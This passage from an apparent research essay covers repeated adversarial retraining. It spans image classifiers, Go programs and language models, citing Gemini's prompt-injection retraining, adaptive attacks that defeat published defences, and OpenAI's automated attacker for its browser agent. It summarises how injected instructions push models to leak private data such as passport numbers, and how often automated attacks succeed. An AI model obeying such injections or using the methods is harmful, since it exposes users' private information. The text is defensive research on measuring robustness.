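Dai and colleagues measured how much resistance to old attacks a CIFAR-10 image classifier keeps as it learns to resist new ones. The classifier met four kinds of attack in a fixed order:

- a change limited in its total size,
- a spatial distortion,
- a change limited at each pixel, and
- a shift in colours.

The classifier trained on the first kind of attack for 100 passes through the data, then for 10 more passes each time a new kind was introduced. The tests reran every attack on each updated model, so the attacker could adapt its altered images to that model but could not invent a new kind of attack.

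When the updates used only the newest attack, forgetting was severe. Accuracy under spatial distortion was 54.5% after the update for that attack, 11.2% after the next update and 3.9% after the final one.

Dai and colleagues reduce forgetting with a regularisation term, which is an extra penalty in the training loss. Let h(x) be the list of scores that the network gives to the possible labels of an image x, before it converts them to probabilities. For m training images, the penalty is

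(λ/m) Σ max over allowed x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x_i)‖,

where x′ is an altered version of image x_i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term discourages the network from changing its scores much when an attacker changes the image.

The penalty is motivated by a bound on the difference between a model's losses under two attacks. If changing the scores by one unit changes the loss by at most M, then the two losses differ by at most M times the average distance that each attack can move the scores, summed over the two attacks, plus a sampling error. If neither attack can move the scores far, a model that resists one should also do reasonably well against the other. The penalty directly reduces only the distance for the attack used in training, so experiments are needed to check whether the other distance also falls.

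The table compares several ways of updating the classifier. Union accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under all four attacks. The sampled mix draws one known attack for each batch of images and is more likely to draw attacks that currently cause more errors.

| Training rule | Final union accuracy | Hours for the three updates | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 2.5% | 7.5 | 16.1 |
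| Newest attack only, with penalty | 19.2% | 10.7 | 27.9 |
| Sampled mix of known attacks | 29.4% | 7.0 | 15.7 |
| Sampled mix, with penalty | 34.9% | 9.7 | 26.9 |
| Worst known attack on each image | 36.0% | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| New model trained on all four, worst attack on each image | 37.4% | – | 61.1 |

Replaying old attacks helped more than the penalty did, though adding the penalty to the sampled mix raised union accuracy by another 5.5 percentage points. Training on the worst known attack for each image did slightly better without any penalty and took about the same total time, but its updates became slower as the list of attacks grew. The last update took 8.5 hours, compared with 3.4 for the sampled mix with the penalty. Attackers can exploit the old model until the update is ready.

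The penalty was most useful before a new attack arrived. It raised the initial classifier's accuracy under spatial distortion, which the classifier had never trained on, from 2% to 48%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 91.2% to 89.4%.

This protection has limits. In a separate test with a weaker penalty, an initial classifier correctly classified only 5.9% of images under all twelve kinds of attack, up from 0.1% without the penalty. Penalties based on random noise, which take less computation, improved the initial model's resistance to unfamiliar attacks but often harmed later updates. On two other image datasets, training a new model on all the attacks worked better than updating the old one. The main experiment also ended after the third update and did not include a search for a new kind of attack on the final model.

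### Fresh attacks on language models

Google retrained its Gemini language model to resist prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes one full round of retraining and renewed attack. In the tests, the attacker tried to make the model send out private information, such as a passport number, while it handled a user's email or calendar. Three automated search programs, which could query the model but not see its weights, looked for a single text that would work across many conversations.

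The developers used these programs to generate thousands of successful attacks, paired them with safe responses and trained Gemini 2.5 on the results. They also used reinforcement learning. The training covered the email tool but not the calendar tool.

On a set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks fitted to Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The developers then ran the search programs again on Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate of the best attack each program found.

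| Search program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attack success rate falls by an average of 47 percentage points, but this overstates the defence's strength because an attacker can choose the best program. With TAP, the rate falls by 46 points for email but only 5 for the calendar tool, which was left out of the training. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested it only with the old attacks.

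The two tests used different scenarios, so the difference between 18% and 94.6% doesn't isolate the advantage of fresh attacks. Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than Gemini 2.0, so retraining on attacks was not the only change. Greater capability doesn't guarantee robustness, and Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. They noticed no loss of general ability from the adversarial training.

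New attacks fitted to a defended model aren't always stronger than old ones fitted to the undefended model. Shi and colleagues also tested eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0, such as filters and warnings, against the three search programs. In 8 of the 24 combinations, the old attacks did better. The researchers suspect that some defences give a search program less useful feedback without removing the weakness. A defender therefore has to test both kinds of attack.

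Adding one of these defences to the retrained model, a prompt warning not to reveal private information, reduced TAP's success on the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. But some users want the model to share private information with people they trust, and Shi and colleagues caution that the warning may work less well against attacks with several steps.

Defences trained on a fixed collection of attacks have done worse. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against attackers with large computing budgets who could adapt to each design. Three of these defences had trained a language model on known attacks:

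| Defence | Purpose | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | Resist prompt injection | 96% |
| StruQ | Resist prompt injection | 100% |
| Circuit Breakers | Refuse harmful requests | 100% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded. The tests used different tasks for different defences, so the success rates can't be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues argue that training has produced meaningful robustness only when it generates new attacks against the current model, and only against the kinds of attack it uses. Their study didn't retrain the defences on the new attacks, so the results show that one response by the attacker can defeat a defence, but not what would happen over further rounds of retraining and attack.

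MELON, another of the twelve defences, runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt and looks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so keeping the design secret offered only limited protection.

Automated tests can also underestimate the danger. On a selected group of tasks and defences, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

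OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a rapid response loop that generates attacks against the current model. The automated attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It can try an attack in a simulator, read the browser agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack before submitting it. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently succeed.

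OpenAI's internal attacker has an advantage over outside attackers because only it can see the agent's full reasoning. It found strategies that had not appeared in the company's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. OpenAI also plans to imitate attacks it observes in use and add them to the retraining loop. However, its account doesn't include success rates before and after retraining, the number of rounds, or the costs, so outsiders can't judge how much the loop has achieved.

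### What a new attack costs

Retraining could still be worthwhile if it made each new attack require much more compute. Tseng and colleagues recorded the compute both sides used in each round of the Go experiment. The last column gives the defender's highest visit count in the attacker's training games, a rough guide to how far the attacker progressed.

| Round | Defender's GPU-days | Attacker's GPU-days | Defender's highest visits |
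|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

A defender who wants to find weaknesses before real attackers do must run both the attacks and the retraining, and the attacks took 18 times as much computing. An outside attacker can skip the earlier rounds and train only against the final version. One of the two attackers that did so used 1,401 GPU-days, including those used for its starting model. That is 5% of the computing behind the final version, counting the original KataGo and the attackers used to retrain it.

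Attacks probably became harder in the middle rounds, when attackers made slow progress even against a defender that searched little. But the compute used also reflects the experimenters' choices. They stopped some runs early and estimate that an unnecessary training stage in round 4 wasted 420 GPU-days.

The compute needed to attack the final version of KataGo depended on how much KataGo searched. At 256 visits, a fresh attacker won more than 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days of training, which was less compute than the original attacker had needed to exploit the original KataGo. At 4,096 visits, a fresh attacker won only 4% of games after 1,401 GPU-days, whereas the original attacker had reached 97% after 2,223. Retraining therefore seems to have increased the compute needed for an attack mainly when KataGo could search deeply.

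Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. A stalled attack may be close to a similar breakthrough or may never improve, and Tseng and colleagues say they can't predict which.

For Gemini, the number of queries TAP needed fell after retraining, from 2,700 to 2,160 for email and from 4,320 to 2,160 for the calendar tool. The email attack became much less successful, so the attacker achieved less for its effort, but the calendar attack was almost as successful as before. A highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash model cost less than $10 to create.

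In Go, the compute needed to find attacks limited the number of retraining rounds, so Tseng and colleagues propose more efficient search methods that would give the defender more varied attacks to train on. They found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, which leaves open the possibility that training on a large enough collection of attacks would also protect against the others. More efficient search methods would presumably help outside attackers too.

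### Measuring regret

None of these studies reports regret, but the measurements of Dai and colleagues are detailed enough to estimate it. In the estimate below, each new kind of attack is one round and hits the model deployed before the update. The loss is the share of images that this model gets wrong. The comparator is the model with the lowest total loss in their main experiment, which comes from the second update of the sampled mix with the penalty.

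| New attack | Sampled mix | Sampled mix with penalty | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial distortion | 0.979 | 0.518 | 0.385 |
| Change at each pixel | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.634 |
| Colour shift | 0.375 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Total | 2.210 | 1.642 | 1.297 |

Regret is therefore at least 0.913 without the penalty and 0.345 with it, or about 0.30 and 0.12 per round. Most of the improvement came from the first new attack, before either defender had updated its model. A measure based only on the final model would miss that improvement, because it leaves out the harm done while the defender is still learning.

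These figures also estimate policy regret if the order of the attacks doesn't depend on the defender's choices. Each model was tested on new images altered to fool it, so the comparator's results weren't improved by using images designed to fool a different model.

Ordinary regret and policy regret differ for Go. The December 2023 and May 2024 versions of KataGo can be treated as two rounds, each against the ring attacker trained for that version. At 4,096 visits, their losses were 0.65 and 0.75, a total of 1.40. Using the May version in both rounds against the same two attackers would have given losses of 0.03 and 0.75, a total of 0.78. Ordinary regret is therefore at least 0.62, or 0.31 per round.

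The May version lost only 3% of games to the first attacker because it had trained on positions from that attacker. If it had been in use from the start, attackers could have trained against it. If they had won 75% of games in each round, its loss rates summed over the two rounds would have been 1.50, compared with 1.40 for the two deployed versions. Deploying the May version earlier might therefore not have stopped the attacks, even though the ordinary regret was large.

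Tseng and colleagues instead compare the program with a person of ordinary skill. A program fails their test if such a person could take over some of its decisions and reliably get a much better result without the benefit of hindsight. All the defended Go programs fail, since even an amateur could avoid the decisive mistakes. Better play is therefore possible, though possibly not by any neural network in the defender's set of models.

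A study could measure regret directly in five steps:

1. Save every deployed model and every attack in a form that researchers can replay.
2. After the last round, train several new models on the complete record of attacks.
3. Replay every attack against every saved and new model. Subtract the lowest total loss from the total loss of the deployed models.
4. Run several independent searches for fresh attacks on each deployed model, all with the same budget. The difference from the recorded loss gives a lower estimate of the damage that attackers left undone.
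5. To estimate policy regret, choose a few comparators and let attackers respond to each one for the full number of rounds while it stays fixed.

Step 3 can underestimate regret, because training may miss the best model in hindsight. A low figure might mean that the defender learned well or that the researchers failed to find a good comparator. Dai and colleagues did part of step 2 when they trained new models on all four attacks, but they compared only the final results. Tseng and colleagues played all the Go attackers against all the defended versions, so they had most of what step 3 requires.

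Running new attacks takes the most compute. The nine attack runs in Go took 5,114 GPU-days, so repeating them against three comparators would take about 15,000, more than half of the compute used for the final version. Each attack would also need several runs, adding to that total, because one search can get stuck where another succeeds. Small samples can also miss rare failures, since an attacker that wins none of 200 games could still have a true win rate of about 1.5%.

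Nine rounds are also too few to test the theory. With ten models and nine rounds, the Hedge bound on total regret is about 3.2, or 0.36 per round, so even poor learning could satisfy it. Checking whether regret grows like √T would take hundreds of rounds, with models and attacks that need much less compute than those in Go. Prompt injection may be a more practical setting, since TAP needed only a few thousand queries to find a new attack.
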